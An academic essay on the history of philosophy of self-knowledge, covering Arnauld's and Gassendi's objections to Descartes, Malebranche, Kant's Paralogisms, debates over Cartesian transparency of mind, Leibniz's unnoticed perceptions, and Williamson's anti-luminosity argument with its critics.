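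If one side of a triangle is a diameter of a circle and the opposite corner lies on the circle, the triangle is right-angled. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square on the diameter then equals the sum of the squares on the other two sides. Arnauld imagines someone who is certain that the triangle is right-angled but has never learned the theorem, or denies it because of some fallacy. Reasoning as Descartes does, this person clearly and distinctly perceives that the triangle is right-angled but doubts that the equality holds. He infers that the equality is not part of the triangle's essence, and that God could make a right-angled triangle without it.

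God could not do this. The only reply Arnauld could think of was that this person does not clearly and distinctly perceive that the triangle is right-angled. But the person is as certain that it is right-angled as Descartes is that he exists because he is thinking.

It is a fallacy to conclude that a thing lacks a property, or could exist without it, because I know the thing has some other property and do not know that it has this one. Doubt is an especially poor guide here, because whether I doubt something depends on how I think of it. Before he learned the truth, Oedipus could doubt whether the killer of Laius was still alive, but he could not doubt that he himself was. If he had concluded that he was not the killer, he would have made the same mistake as someone who argues, "I can doubt that my body exists, I cannot doubt that I exist, so I am not my body." Descartes avoids this mistake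 in the Second Meditation, where he admits that the body he is doubting might be the very self that he knows. In the Sixth Meditation, he argues from what he can clearly understand rather than from doubt. Arnauld chose a geometer for his example because a geometer's understanding is also clear, though limited.

Arnauld also suggested how the error could arise. Geometers conceive of a line as length without breadth, though no length exists without breadth. Similarly, a thinking thing might be a body with the special power of thought, and Descartes might be considering it without its bodily attributes. Since Descartes inferred his existence from his thinking, it is no surprise that his idea of himself contains only thinking, but it does not follow that he has no body.

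### Complete and adequate knowledge

Descartes begins his answer in the Fourth Replies by admitting that "there may be much within me that I'm not yet aware of". When he wrote the Second Meditation, for example, he was supposing himself not yet aware that his mind could move his body or that the two formed a unit. But he says he could exist with only what he had already found. God could therefore have created him without any of the attributes he was unaware of, and whatever a thing can exist without does not belong to its essence.

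Descartes then denies that his proof requires *adequate knowledge*, which is knowledge of every property of a thing. God has adequate knowledge of everything and knows that he has it. A created mind may have adequate knowledge of many things, but it can never be sure that its knowledge of any of them is adequate unless God reveals this. To have such knowledge, a mind needs only enough power to grasp the thing. To be sure of having it, the mind would also have to know that God had put nothing more into the thing, and he thinks this would take a power of knowing equal to God's infinite power.

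One can make much the same point without mentioning God. Someone who has written down every property of a thing still needs a reason to believe that nothing is missing, and rereading the list will not give them one. Descartes makes no exception for knowledge of oneself, so on his view even a person who knew everything in their own mind could not be certain that they did.

Nobody could use the proof if it required adequate knowledge, so Descartes asks only for *complete knowledge*, which means understanding something well enough to recognise that it is a substance, a thing that can exist by itself. A hand is complete when considered alone but incomplete when considered as part of a body. Likewise, he thinks, a mind is complete in itself but incomplete in relation to the human being it forms with the body. By contrast, nobody can understand a geometer's line, a length without breadth, as something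 that exists by itself. Descartes concludes that he can know he has not made his idea of himself inadequate by leaving something out, even though he cannot know that the idea is adequate.

He finds three differences between the triangle and the mind. First, mind and body are both things, whereas a triangular thing may be a substance but the equality of the squares is only a property. Second, nobody can clearly understand that the squares are equal without understanding that the triangle is right-angled, but we can understand mind without body and body without mind. Third, we can think of the triangle without thinking of the equality, but we cannot clearly understand the triangle as *lacking* it, whereas we can understand a mind while denying that it has any bodily attribute.

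The point about things and properties does not help Descartes much. Arnauld's worry was that the thinking thing might turn out to be bodily, and being bodily is a property, like the equality of the squares. Descartes also seems to be wrong that one cannot understand the equality without realising that the triangle is right-angled. A carpenter can measure the sides of a triangle as 6, 8 and 10, and work out that 36 and 64 make 100, without realising that one of the angles is a right angle. Euclid needed a separate proof that such a triangle is right-angled. Descartes makes his claim look true by speaking of the square on "the hypotenuse", a word that applies only to right-angled triangles.

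Leaving a property out of an idea is different from ruling it out. Arnauld's confused geometer says that the squares are unequal, but he does not clearly understand how they could be, and he would find a contradiction if he followed the proof. Descartes is confident that nobody will ever find a contradiction in the idea of a mind without a body, but the geometer saw none either until he saw the proof. Descartes replies that the concept of mind does not involve anything bodily, "even indirectly and obliquely". In 1641, the concept of water did not involve hydrogen either. Anyone could have conceived of water while denying that it contained hydrogen, and no analysis of the concept would have corrected them.

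Descartes could answer that people in 1641 knew water only by its look and taste, whereas we know the mind by its nature. He does tell Gassendi that the whole nature of the mind consists in thinking. If this is true, the proof succeeds, but it is what Arnauld had asked him to prove. Descartes has shown that he is not arguing from ignorance, and that he does not need to know everything about himself to know that he is not a body. But he does need to know that thinking is enough for something to exist, and a person who believes that thinking is something brains do will deny this without being confused.

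Vaidya (2025), in *Conceivability, possibility and essence*, revisits Arnauld's triangle by considering geometries in which Pythagoras' theorem fails. On a globe, a path from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round it and back to the Pole forms a triangle with three right angles and three equal sides. The square on one side therefore cannot equal the sum of the squares on the other two. This seems to help Descartes, since God could apparently make a right-angled triangle without the Pythagorean property. But Vaidya argues that Arnauld has a powerful response once we ask what the essence of the triangle is across all geometries. Arnauld's own description also helps him, because he began with a triangle in a semicircle, and the angle in a semicircle is guaranteed to be a right angle only on a flat surface.

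### Wine and wax

Near the end of the Second Meditation, Descartes considers a piece of wax, which remains the same wax although its colour, hardness and shape change. He argues that he grasps what the wax is with his mind, not his senses, and that whatever leads him to believe that the wax exists is even better evidence that he exists. He concludes that he knows his own mind better than he knows any body. Gassendi thought that if Descartes was right that the thinker is not a body, we had still learned remarkably little about it.

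Gassendi replied that this showed only that the mind exists, which nobody had questioned, when he had hoped to learn what it is. Calling it a "thing" is uninformative, because stones and flies are things too. Adding that it *thinks* is informative, but everyone already knew that they think. He said that people who want to learn more about wine will not be satisfied to hear that it is a liquid that comes from grapes, is red or white, and makes people drunk. They want to know its ingredients and their proportions, and he thought Descartes should have given a similar "chemical" account of himself. Descartes had not ruled out that the thinker was a thin vapour spread through the body.

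Descartes asked scornfully whether Gassendi wanted to know the colour, smell or taste of the mind, or how much salt, sulphur and mercury it contained. He said that we only ever learn a substance's attributes, and that the more of them we know, the better we understand its nature. The wax is white and hard and can melt, and for each of these attributes the mind has a corresponding power to know that the wax has it. These powers are different, since a person born blind can have one without another. So, however many attributes we discover in anything, we can list as many in the mind, and the mind's nature is the one we know best.

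On this way of counting, the mind never comes out less well known than anything else, because every discovery about another thing also adds an entry to the mind's own list. But the entries are all much alike, and someone could list every song a radio had ever played without knowing what was inside it. Gassendi was asking what is inside the mind. Descartes can fairly object that this question assumes minds have ingredients, as wine does, and that he has seen no reason to believe they do. His reply at least shows that "a thinking thing" need not be an empty description, since there are many kinds of thinking to tell apart. But he relies on more than self-examination to tell them apart, because a sighted person learns from the blind that one can know hardness without knowing colour.

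### Feeling pain and knowing what it is

Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, accepted most of Descartes's philosophy, including the cogito and the view that mind and body are distinct. But he agreed with Gassendi that we do not know the nature of the mind. He held that ideas are the patterns in God's mind by which God creates things, not states of our own minds, and that we understand a thing's nature when God lets us see its idea. In his view, God shows us the idea of extension, which is why we can do geometry, but does not show us the idea of the soul, so we know our own souls only by consciousness, or inner feeling.

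Malebranche, in *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion*, has his spokesman Theodore ask the younger Aristes whether God feels our pain. Aristes says no, since pain makes people miserable, but agrees that God knows about it. Theodore concludes that knowing pain is not the same as feeling it. When Aristes asks whether feeling pain is not also a way of knowing it, Theodore is willing to let him use the word, so long as he admits that it is not *clear* knowledge. The argument is this:

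1. God knows pain perfectly and never feels it.
2. So knowing what pain is does not consist in feeling it.
3. To know something clearly is to have a clear idea of its nature and to discover by reasoning how it is related to other things, as geometers do with triangles.
4. Inner feeling gives us no such idea of pain, or of the soul that suffers it.
5. So from inner feeling we learn that we suffer, but not what pain is or what we are.

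If God knows pain without feeling it, then feeling pain is not necessary for knowing it, but it might still be sufficient. Malebranche therefore also needs to show that people do not learn the nature of pain by feeling it. This is plausible, since people can have headaches every week for years without being able to say what a headache is.

He also has an argument that does not depend on what God feels. Someone who has never tasted melon, he says, could not discover by consulting an idea of the soul whether their soul was capable of that sensation. But someone who has never seen a figure with a thousand sides can work out that a body could have that shape, and a good deal else about it. Nolan and Whipple (2005), in *Self-Knowledge in Descartes and Malebranche*, reconstruct the argument as follows. If we had a clear idea of a substance, we could know of every state it could be in without experience.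 We cannot know any of the mind's sensations in this way, so we have no clear idea of the mind.

Nolan and Whipple reply on Descartes's behalf that he never accepted the first premise. He thought that a clear and distinct idea of a substance reveals its general attributes, and that we can discover by reflection that the mind perceives and wills, just as we can discover by thinking about bodies that they can have shapes and move. Many more truths follow from the idea of extension because we can divide extension into parts in endless ways, whereas Descartes holds that the mind has no parts. They also object to Malebranche's examples, arguing that for Descartes the properties of a perfect triangle are not states of any actual body, since he believed that there were no perfect triangles in nature.

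This defends Descartes's consistency well, but it does not undermine Malebranche's contrast. Nolan and Whipple grant that we can know "only a very few truths" about the mind without experience. People who want to know themselves will learn little by thinking about what a mind is, and must wait to see what they feel.

Malebranche held that what we feel in ourselves is really there, but that there may be a great deal more to the soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010) quotes a passage from *The Search after Truth* in which he writes that what we know of our soul "might be almost nothing compared to what it is in itself", and that this knowledge is imperfect but not false.

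Malebranche could still be a dualist because his argument for dualism begins from the idea of body. We can think of extension without thinking of anything else, so extension is a substance, and the only states it can have are shapes and motions. Pains and thoughts are neither, so no body could have them. This argument doesn't require a complete understanding of the mind, the part of Descartes's proof that Arnauld had attacked, but it raises the same problem about body. Aristes asks how Theodore knows that there is nothing more to bodies than extension, and Theodore answers that we should attribute to matter only what we find in our idea of it. By that rule, Arnauld's geometer could have denied that his right triangle has the Pythagorean property, because he did not find it in his idea of the triangle.

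### Kant on the "I" of "I think"

Malebranche thought the soul has a nature that God could show us. Kant doubted that the thought "I think" presents us with any object whose nature we could investigate. He held that knowing an object requires both a concept and an *intuition*, a representation in which we encounter a particular thing. He thought that human beings receive intuitions only through the senses, including an inner sense through which our own feelings and thoughts appear to us one after another in time.

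The Transcendental Deduction is the part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* where Kant argues that certain basic concepts apply to all experience. In section 25 (B157–158 in the second edition of 1787), he says that when I am simply conscious of myself as thinking, I am conscious only *that* I am, not of myself as I appear or as I am in myself. To know myself I would also need an intuition of myself, and the only one I have comes through inner sense, so I know myself only as I appear to myself. When Maria knows that she is glad, she knows something about herself as she appears. Her bare consciousness that she is thinking adds no further fact about what she is.

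The chapter on the Paralogisms applies this to rational psychology, a supposed science that tried to prove, from "I think" alone, that the soul was a simple and lasting substance. A paralogism is a fallacious argument. Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, sets out the main one as a syllogism:

1. Whatever we cannot think of except as subject does not exist except as subject, and is therefore substance.
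2. A thinking being, considered merely as such, cannot be thought of except as subject.
3. Therefore it exists only as subject, that is, as substance.

The argument only looks valid, because "thought" changes its meaning between the premises. In the first premise we are thinking of a thing, such as we might meet in intuition, and "subject" means something that has properties and is not a property of something else. In the second premise we notice only that in every judgement I make, I am the one who judges, without thinking of any thing. It follows only that when I think about my own existence, I must use "I" as the subject of the judgement. This truth about judging leaves open whether I am a substance, a state of something else, or many things working together.

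Kant identifies three similar errors. The first is to infer that I am a simple thing without parts because the "I" in any one thought is single. The second is to infer that one substance lasts through all the experiences I am aware of because I am conscious of myself as the same in each. The third is to infer that I could exist without the things outside me, including my body, because I can distinguish myself from them. It would be a similar mistake to think that a single place called "here" travels with me because I am always here wherever I go.

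Arnauld and Kant thus object to different steps. Arnauld grants that Descartes clearly perceives a thing, but asks whether he has missed some of its properties. Kant holds that in "I think" we do not perceive a thing at all, so we cannot discover its properties by looking more closely. He adds that even a simple soul, one without parts, might not be immortal. The philosopher Moses Mendelssohn had noticed that such a soul, though it cannot fall apart, might still vanish. He argued that this was also impossible because a soul without parts could not lose its existence little by little, and would have to exist at one moment and not at another with no time in between. Kant replied that even a thing without parts could fade away, since its powers, including consciousness, have degrees and could diminish to nothing.

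Kant also argued against materialism. He claimed that nothing in space is simple, so nobody can explain the unity of the thinking "I" in material terms, and he concluded that we cannot know from self-consciousness whether we are souls or bodies. His argument against materialism is weak by his own standards, because he had just insisted that the "I" is single only in its role in thought. Something with many parts can fill a single role, as a committee does when it issues one decision.

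### How much more can we know?

Descartes's answer to Gassendi, that nobody can show *that* they exist without also knowing something of *what* they are, can serve as a reply to Kant. Descartes has a point, because the meditator discovers that he exists as someone who is doubting. Kant accepts this much, and says that the proposition is "I exist thinking". But he would say that "thinking" describes what I am doing, and that I can know what something is doing without knowing anything about its nature. If I hear knocking in the next room, I know that something is knocking, but it might be my son or a loose shutter.

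Others have objected that Kant makes self-knowledge poorer than it is. In *Ontological Destruction of the Kantian Critique of the Paralogism of Rational Psychology*, the French phenomenologist Michel Henry holds that Kant completely fails to determine what kind of being the ego has, and that he tries to pass this failure off as a metaphysical impossibility. Kant is vulnerable here because his conclusion depends on the premise that all our intuition is sensible, which means we can only think "I" or observe our states through inner sense. If we are also aware of our own thinking simply in doing it, as phenomenologists maintain, Kant has left out a kind of self-awareness that may be rich.

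Even if we were aware of our own thinking more fully than Kant allows, this awareness would still be what Malebranche called inner feeling. Someone might be vividly aware of thinking, willing and suffering without being able to tell whether a soul or a brain was doing them. To answer Kant on that question, one would have to show that what the thinker is aware of in thinking is the thinker's own nature, and Arnauld's objection would then arise again.

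But one could know every thought one has without knowing whether one is a soul or a brain. Descartes admitted to Arnauld that there might be much in him of which he was unaware, but he still believed that he could not have a thought without being aware of it, which Arnauld also doubted.

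## Whether every thought is known to its thinker

Arnauld doubted Descartes because he thought there may be many things in a mind that the mind is not aware of. He wrote that an infant in the womb has the power to think but is not aware of having it. Descartes answered that a mind, considered as a thinking thing, self-evidently contains nothing of which it is not conscious. Many later philosophers have taken answers like this to mean that the mind knows everything in it. Gilbert Ryle attacked this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He wrote that philosophers since Descartes had held that a mind is necessarily aware of its own states and operations, and that this awareness cannot be mistaken. On this view, whenever I hope for something or remember it, "I must, ipso facto, know that I do so".

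Ryle's description combines self-intimation with infallibility. Descartes's answer to Arnauld does not go so far, since it is about being conscious and not about knowing. To get self-intimation out of it, one has to argue as follows:

1. If I have a thought, I am conscious of it.
2. If I am conscious of a thought, I know that I have it.
3. So if I have a thought, I know that I have it.

People today usually object to premise 1 because they believe in unconscious wishes and beliefs. Descartes accepted it, but Paul (2018), in *Descartes's Anti-Transparency and the Need for Radical Doubt*, argues that Descartes rejected premise 2. Much of the evidence comes from what Descartes wrote about other people.

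### People who do not know what they believe

In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes says that to find out what the people around him believed, he paid more attention to what they did than to what they said. People are not always willing to say what they believe, and he also thought that "many people do not know what they believe", because it takes one act of thinking to hold a belief and a second to know that one holds it, and people often get no further than the first. A neighbour who watches a man's behaviour may therefore know the man's beliefs better than the man does.

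In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes adds that the people most agitated by their passions are not the ones who know them best. He counts passions among the perceptions that the close alliance of soul and body makes confused and obscure. A man in a rage is conscious of it throughout, but he is in a poor position to recognize what it is.

Someone who accepts Ryle's reading of Descartes can reply that these people have not attended to their thoughts. On this version of the thesis, anyone who attends to a thought will know it, though merely having the thought is not enough. Paul answers with cases in which people do attend and still go wrong. In a letter of 1641, Descartes allows that someone may conceive of a thing (grasp it with the intellect) while believing that they are imagining it (picturing it). In another letter, he allows that people may overestimate the strength of their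 own beliefs, particularly in matters of faith. In the Third Meditation, he admits that he had thought he clearly perceived that objects outside him caused his sensations and fully resembled them, when he had only been in the habit of believing it.

Whoever mistakes conceiving for imagining has a false belief about a thought they are having and attending to. This is a counterexample to infallibility, even if the thesis covers only introspective beliefs. People can also be ignorant of what their own thoughts contain. Descartes held that the idea of a triangle contains the truth that its angles add up to two right angles, though a person can contemplate the idea for a long time without noticing this. Paul compares it to looking at a treasure chest without seeing all the treasures inside. For Descartes, this is ignorance of the content of one's own idea, not just of geometry.

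Hatfield's *Transparency of Mind* adds a case in which a whole act of thinking goes unnoticed. Descartes thought that we see how big something is by combining the angle it takes up in our view with how far away it appears to be. On his account, this takes an act of judgement, but we make it so fast from long habit that we mistake it for simply seeing. Hardly any adults have ever known that they make such judgements, though they make them all day.

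### Consciousness and reflection in Descartes

Descartes can hold that we are conscious of all this only if being conscious of a thought requires little. He explained how little in July 1648, when Arnauld had again raised the subject of infants. His examples are the pain an infant feels when wind distends its intestines and the pleasure it feels when sweet blood nourishes it. He calls these simple thoughts direct, and compares them to vision that depends on the first impact of rays of light. When an adult feels something and notices at the same time that they have not felt it before, he calls the noticing reflection. This second perception belongs to the intellect alone, although it is so closely linked to the sensation that the two seem indistinguishable.

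Paul's name for what the infant has is basic consciousness. It comes with every thought and needs no further act, so it closely resembles what phenomenologists call pre-reflective self-awareness. Paul quotes an example from Alison Simmons, in which a person thinking about celery is aware at once of the celery and of thinking about it, because the thought has itself as well as the celery for an object. Pierre-Silvain Régis, a follower of Descartes, put it in terms of light. We need no second light in order to see the light, and in the same way we need no second thought in order to be aware of a thought. (If we did, we should need a third for the second, and so on without end.)

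Descartes's texts do not fit this account perfectly. He told another critic, the Jesuit Pierre Bourdin, that the thought by which we become aware of something does not differ from the thought by which we become aware that we *were* aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the past tense casts doubt on whether these can be one thought, since a thought about what I was aware of a moment ago seems to come after the original thought. Descartes may have been conflating basic consciousness with reflection. The standard English translation also uses "awareness" for both his word for consciousness and his word for knowledge, which Paul thinks has encouraged people to accept premise 2 without noticing that it is a premise.

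Simmons (2012), in *Cartesian Consciousness Reconsidered*, holds that Descartes consistently regarded all thoughts as conscious but could distinguish types and degrees of consciousness. *Explaining Cartesian Consciousness*, a short discussion of her paper, highlights two of her concepts, degrees of consciousness and what she calls "phenomenal confusion". The quick judgement about size would then be only slightly conscious, and the person would confuse it with seeing. Hatfield takes the essence of the Cartesian mind to be the power to represent things, and consciousness to be secondary. In his view, Descartes allows for bare perceptions that the thinker does not notice as well as reflective ones that the thinker does notice.

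Simmons and Hatfield agree about most of the cases and differ mainly over whether an unnoticed thought should be called conscious. Simmons's reading fits better with what Descartes told Arnauld, but she needs to explain in what sense a judgement is conscious if its thinker cannot find it. Hatfield avoids that problem, but he has to take "conscious" in a very weak sense wherever Descartes says that all thought is conscious.

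### Is it certain even that one is thinking?

A person who attends to a thought may be wrong about its kind, strength or content. This does not imply that they could fail to know that they are thinking at all, but Paul believes Descartes accepted that they could.

His argument turns on Descartes's requirement that certain knowledge needs a clear and distinct perception, and a distinct perception is one so sharply separated from all others that it contains only what is clear. Descartes's example of a perception that is clear but not distinct is a severe pain. The sufferer perceives the pain very clearly, but mixes it up with an obscure judgement that there is something in the foot resembling the pain. For Descartes, pain is a thought and exists only in the mind. Paul then reasons like this:

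1. I know with certainty that a thing exists only if I perceive that thing clearly and distinctly.
2. Until they have doubted the existence of all bodies, people mix up their perceptions of their own thoughts with perceptions of bodies.
3. Perceptions mixed up in this way are not distinct.
4. So people who have not gone through this doubt do not know with certainty that any thought of theirs exists, however carefully they attend to it.

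The remedy is the doubt of the First Meditation. The pain will still feel as if it were in the foot, just as an oar in water still looks bent, but the doubter stops judging that it is there. He judges only that a pain exists, and that judgement is certain. In Paul's view, then, supposing that there is an evil spirit does more than test the meditator's existing beliefs. It also enables him to know that he is thinking, and so that he exists. The "I am thinking, therefore I exist" of the *Discourse* would not give its readers this knowledge, because the *Discourse* does not make them doubt all bodies.

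Paul supports this with letters in which Descartes complains about the *Discourse*. The most important, because it concerns the soul as well as God, is a letter of May 1637 thought to be to Jean de Silhon. In it, Descartes admits that he left a great defect in the book by not making it easy for everyone to grasp his argument that *nothing is more evident and certain* than the existence of God and the soul. To do so, he would have had to set out the sceptics' strongest arguments against material things.

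But showing that the soul is more certain than bodies requires showing that bodies are less certain, so the letter may mean only that the *Discourse* failed to prove this comparison. Readers of the *Discourse* could still have been certain that they existed. Paul is aware of this reading, and points out that Descartes adds that the same arguments would have accustomed readers to detach their thoughts from the senses. He also cites the *Principles*, where Descartes writes that the only way to free ourselves from our preconceived opinions seems to be to doubt, once in our lives, everything that is in the least uncertain. This is better evidence, although people might know that they are thinking before they have freed themselves from all their preconceived opinions.

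The pain example can also count against Paul. Descartes writes that people do perceive the sensation clearly, and that the obscurity is in the judgement they add to it. If I take a wasp for a bee, I am wrong about what stung me but can still be certain that something did. Likewise, a mistake about where pain is located does not seem to make it uncertain that it hurts. Paul can reply with Descartes's remark that we lack certainty whenever our perception is "even the slightest bit obscure or confused". The disagreement is then about how much of the perception the judgement "it hurts" relies on, and Descartes does not say.

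In another disputed passage, Descartes writes that people who have not philosophised in an orderly way believed themselves more certain of their own existence than of anything else, but took "themselves" to mean their bodies. Paul infers that they were wrong to believe they were certain. It seems at least as natural to say that they were certain they existed but wrong about what they were. If Paul is right, confusion about what one is can prevent one from being certain that one exists, at least by Descartes's very high standard.

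Paul's argument is about knowledge that excludes all doubt. He also argues that introspection does not guarantee even ordinary knowledge of every feature of a thought, since people who mistake one kind of thought for another lack even a true belief about its kind. But a defender of self-transparency could fall back on the weaker claim that anyone who attends to their thinking has ordinary knowledge that they are thinking, and none of Paul's examples is a counterexample to that.

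Others have kept more of the traditional reading. Margaret Wilson, in her 1978 book on Descartes, held that for him merely having a thought gives implicit knowledge of it, and reflecting on it gives explicit knowledge. She admitted that some of his remarks conflict with this and concluded that he was inconsistent. Paul replies that the inconsistency is a problem for her reading and not for Descartes. That is reasonable, although Descartes may have contradicted himself. He did write that we cannot will anything without perceiving that we will it. If perceiving is knowing, this sounds like self-intimation for acts of will.

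Paul also counts Hatfield among those who think that, for Descartes, attending to a thought guarantees knowledge of it. This seems to be a misreading. The words Paul quotes are Hatfield's account of what one passage suggests, and Hatfield goes on to list passages that point the other way, including the one in the Third Meditation about a mistake over clear perceptions. Judging by the *Discourse* and the *Passions*, Ryle's description is wrong about Descartes, and Paul, Simmons and Hatfield all agree on this. Descartes may also have denied that ordinary people have any certainty that they are thinking, but this claim is much less secure.

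### Locke and Leibniz

Ryle's description fits John Locke much better. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke writes that it is "impossible for any one to perceive, without perceiving, that he does perceive", and that when we see, hear, feel, meditate or will anything, we *know* that we do so. Even Arnauld came to hold a similar view, that a kind of reflection belongs to every thought, and wrote that he did not think without knowing that he thought.

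Locke used the principle that there is no thinking without consciousness to argue against Descartes's doctrine that the soul always thinks. We are often conscious of nothing while asleep, so the soul must sometimes not be thinking. "Every drowsy nod", Locke wrote, shakes the doctrine. Descartes could give the same reply he gave about infants, that we were conscious but have forgotten. Waking with no memory of thinking is consistent with both views.

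Leibniz replied to Locke in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, and he gave up the principle itself. He distinguished *perception*, a state of the mind that represents something, from *apperception*, which is consciousness or reflective knowledge of that state. At every moment, he thought, we have an infinity of perceptions without apperception. To explain what he meant, he described standing on the shore and listening to the roar of the sea. His argument comes to this:

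1. I hear the roar.
2. The noises of the single waves make up the roar.
3. To hear a whole, I must hear its parts.
4. I would not notice the noise of any one of these waves if it were alone.
5. So I hear noises that I do not notice.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one. A kitchen scale may show nothing for a grain of rice and half a kilo for a bagful. Each grain presses on the scale without producing a reading of its own. Leibniz would say that each grain must do something, because any number of nothings add up to nothing. That is true, but each wave may only move the eardrum a little, and that is not yet a perception. Leibniz can get from the movement to a perception because he believes in a harmony between soul and body, by which something in the soul corresponds to whatever strikes the sense organs. Without that belief, we can conclude only that each wave affects the listener in some way.

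Leibniz's other example does not depend on adding up parts. People who live beside a mill or a waterfall stop paying attention to the noise. It still reaches their ears, and Leibniz thinks that something in the soul still corresponds to it, but it is no longer new enough to attract their attention or be remembered. Locke has to say either that the miller does not hear the mill or that he hears it consciously and forgets it at once. Neither answer is absurd, though it is odd to suppose that the miller is constantly forgetting a sound he could hear at any moment by listening for it.

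Leibniz complained that the Cartesians disregarded perceptions that we do not apperceive, just as people commonly disregard bodies too small to see. Hatfield thinks the complaint does not apply to Descartes, who had already distinguished bare perception from reflection. On Simmons's reading the two philosophers are also fairly close, because Descartes could say that a miller who no longer notices his mill is still very faintly conscious of it. Leibniz believed that noticeable perceptions arise by degrees from perceptions too minute to notice. He differs from Descartes, on this reading, in holding that below some minimum there is perception without consciousness, but he does not say where that minimum lies.

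### A morning that slowly warms

Leibniz's noises escape notice because they are faint or familiar. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), argues that a person can fail to know that they have a feeling even while giving it their full attention. He calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it holds, one is in a position to know that it does. Luminosity is weaker than self-intimation, because it requires only that one could find out by considering the matter. A feeling that is not luminous is therefore not self-intimating either.

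Suppose that I feel freezing cold at dawn, warm up very slowly, and feel hot by noon. All morning I do nothing but attend to how cold or hot I feel. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and call the successive moments *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to noon, *t*ₙ. If dawn is at six o'clock, there are 21.6 million steps. If the room warms by 20 degrees in all, it warms by less than a millionth of a degree at each step, far too little for me to feel. Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, sets out the argument in five premises, which hold for every moment *t*ᵢ before noon:

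1. If I feel cold at *t*ᵢ, I am in a position to know at *t*ᵢ that I feel cold.
2. If I am in a position to know this at *t*ᵢ, I do know it at *t*ᵢ.
3. If I know at *t*ᵢ that I feel cold, I still feel cold at *t*ᵢ₊₁.
4. I feel cold at *t*₀.
5. I do not feel cold at *t*ₙ.

Premise 1 is that feeling cold is luminous, which Williamson assumes in order to refute. Premise 2 holds because I am doing everything I can to decide whether I feel cold. Premises 4 and 5 describe the morning. Premise 3 is the *margin-for-error principle*.

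These premises lead to a contradiction. I feel cold at *t*₀, so by premise 1 I am in a position to know it, by premise 2 I know it, and by premise 3 I feel cold at *t*₁. The same three steps show that I feel cold at *t*₂. After 21.6 million rounds, it follows that I feel cold at noon, which contradicts premise 5. At least one premise is therefore false, and Williamson rejects premise 1.

He defends premise 3 by arguing that I know something only if I could not easily have been wrong about it, a requirement that philosophers call *safety*. Berker gives the example of a person who decides, out of pessimism alone, that their lottery ticket will lose. Even if it does lose, they did not know it would, because the balls could easily have bounced differently. Suppose that I am confident at *t*ᵢ that I feel cold. A millisecond later I am almost equally confident, on almost the same basis. If I no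 longer felt cold by then, my confidence would be misplaced, and I would have been only narrowly right at *t*ᵢ.

The argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap too. But a version of the paradox about feeling cold would need the principle that if I feel cold at one moment, I feel cold at the next. Premise 3 applies only to moments when I *know* that I feel cold, so its instances can't be chained together without premise 1.

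Williamson's conclusion is clearest at the last moment when I feel cold. (He thinks there must be one because he holds that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though nobody can know where they lie.) I do not feel cold a millisecond later, so by the margin-for-error principle I do not know that I feel cold now. The argument establishes my ignorance only at this one moment. But if I cannot tell apart temperatures that differ by a tenth of a degree, similar reasoning suggests that I feel cold without knowing it for nearly two minutes.

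Berker defends Williamson against the possible objection that nobody can make up their mind in a millisecond. Berker replies that we can keep the number of moments and lengthen the gaps between them. With one-second gaps, the "morning" lasts 250 days, but the logic is the same.

### Replies to the margin for error

Most critics attack premise 3. *Luminous Margins* (Weatherson 2004) begins with Mr Davis, who correctly guesses that 193 plus 245 is 438 but does not know it. Safety should explain why, but the sum could not have been different, so the proposition he believes is true in every similar case. His belief, however, could easily have been different, because he is bad at carrying hundreds and might have guessed 338. Weatherson concludes that a safe belief is one that would be true in all similar cases, even those where its content was different.

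Weatherson then supposes that when Mr Davis feels cold, the same brain state constitutes both the feeling and a belief that he feels cold. On a morning like Williamson's, the belief stops when the feeling does. A millisecond later, it is false that he feels cold, but he no longer believes it. His belief at the earlier moment was therefore safe and may well have been knowledge, and premise 3 is false of him.

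Weatherson does not claim that people are like Mr Davis, and treats whether they are as an open question for empirical research and philosophy. He also distinguishes this belief from the judgement Mr Davis might make by examining his feelings, and grants that Williamson's argument may well show that the judgement is not knowledge. This concedes a lot, because someone who asks Mr Davis at ten o'clock whether he feels cold will get the judgement, with the ordinary word "cold" in it. Maria too makes a judgement when she thinks at lunch that she is glad. If Weatherson is right, feelings may be luminous only to a belief that, like the feeling, contains no words.

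Berker objects more generally that Williamson assumes what his opponents deny. Safety requires that one not have false beliefs in similar cases, whereas the margin-for-error principle requires that the thing be true in similar cases, whether or not one believes it. To get from safety to the principle, Williamson must assume that I go on believing that I feel cold for at least a moment after I have stopped feeling cold. But people who think that feelings are luminous often think that having a feeling is constitutively tied to believing that one has it, so that once I have considered the matter fully, I cannot have one without the other. Berker thinks that Williamson's version of the argument based on degrees of confidence likewise assumes that there is no such tie between the feeling and the confidence.

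Berker has shown that the argument cannot force a determined opponent to give up luminosity. But the opponent has to accept that, remarkably, my belief that I feel cold ends exactly when the feeling does, although I cannot feel any difference between one moment and the next. This is credible if the feeling and the belief are a single state, as in Mr Davis, but much less so if I form the belief by attending to the feeling, since attention, like any skill, has limits.

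Srinivasan (2015), in *Are we luminous?*, defends premise 3 in roughly this spirit. She argues that it follows from a plausible safety requirement and the empirical assumption that, in creatures like us, certain dispositions structure belief. Someone disposed to believe that they feel cold in one situation will tend to believe it in almost identical situations. If she is right, luminosity fails because human belief is too coarse to follow feeling so closely, and no definition of feeling or knowledge settles the matter. *Anti-luminosity* takes a middle course, rejecting both Williamson's argument and the claim that one always knows *whether* one feels cold.

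A defender of self-knowledge could concede the borderline cases of feeling cold, since Weatherson observes that Williamson's counterexamples are always of this kind. One can still hold that whenever I *clearly* feel cold, as when I am freezing at dawn, I am in a position to know that I feel cold. Williamson's chain does not refute this, because its next step would require that I clearly feel cold at the next moment, and premise 3 establishes only that I feel cold then.

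### Why the argument leaves "I exist" alone

Berker notes that Williamson needs a series of cases that starts where a condition holds and ends where it does not, with no detectable change between neighbouring cases. Such a series is easy to find for most conditions. A pain can fade to nothing, the sight of a computer can blur until there no longer seems to be a computer there, and two words that mean the same to a speaker can gradually come to differ in meaning. The condition that I exist is different. I exist at dawn, and to get a contradiction I need a later moment at which I do not exist but am considering whether I do. There is no such moment, so premise 5 has no counterpart and the argument reaches noon without contradiction.

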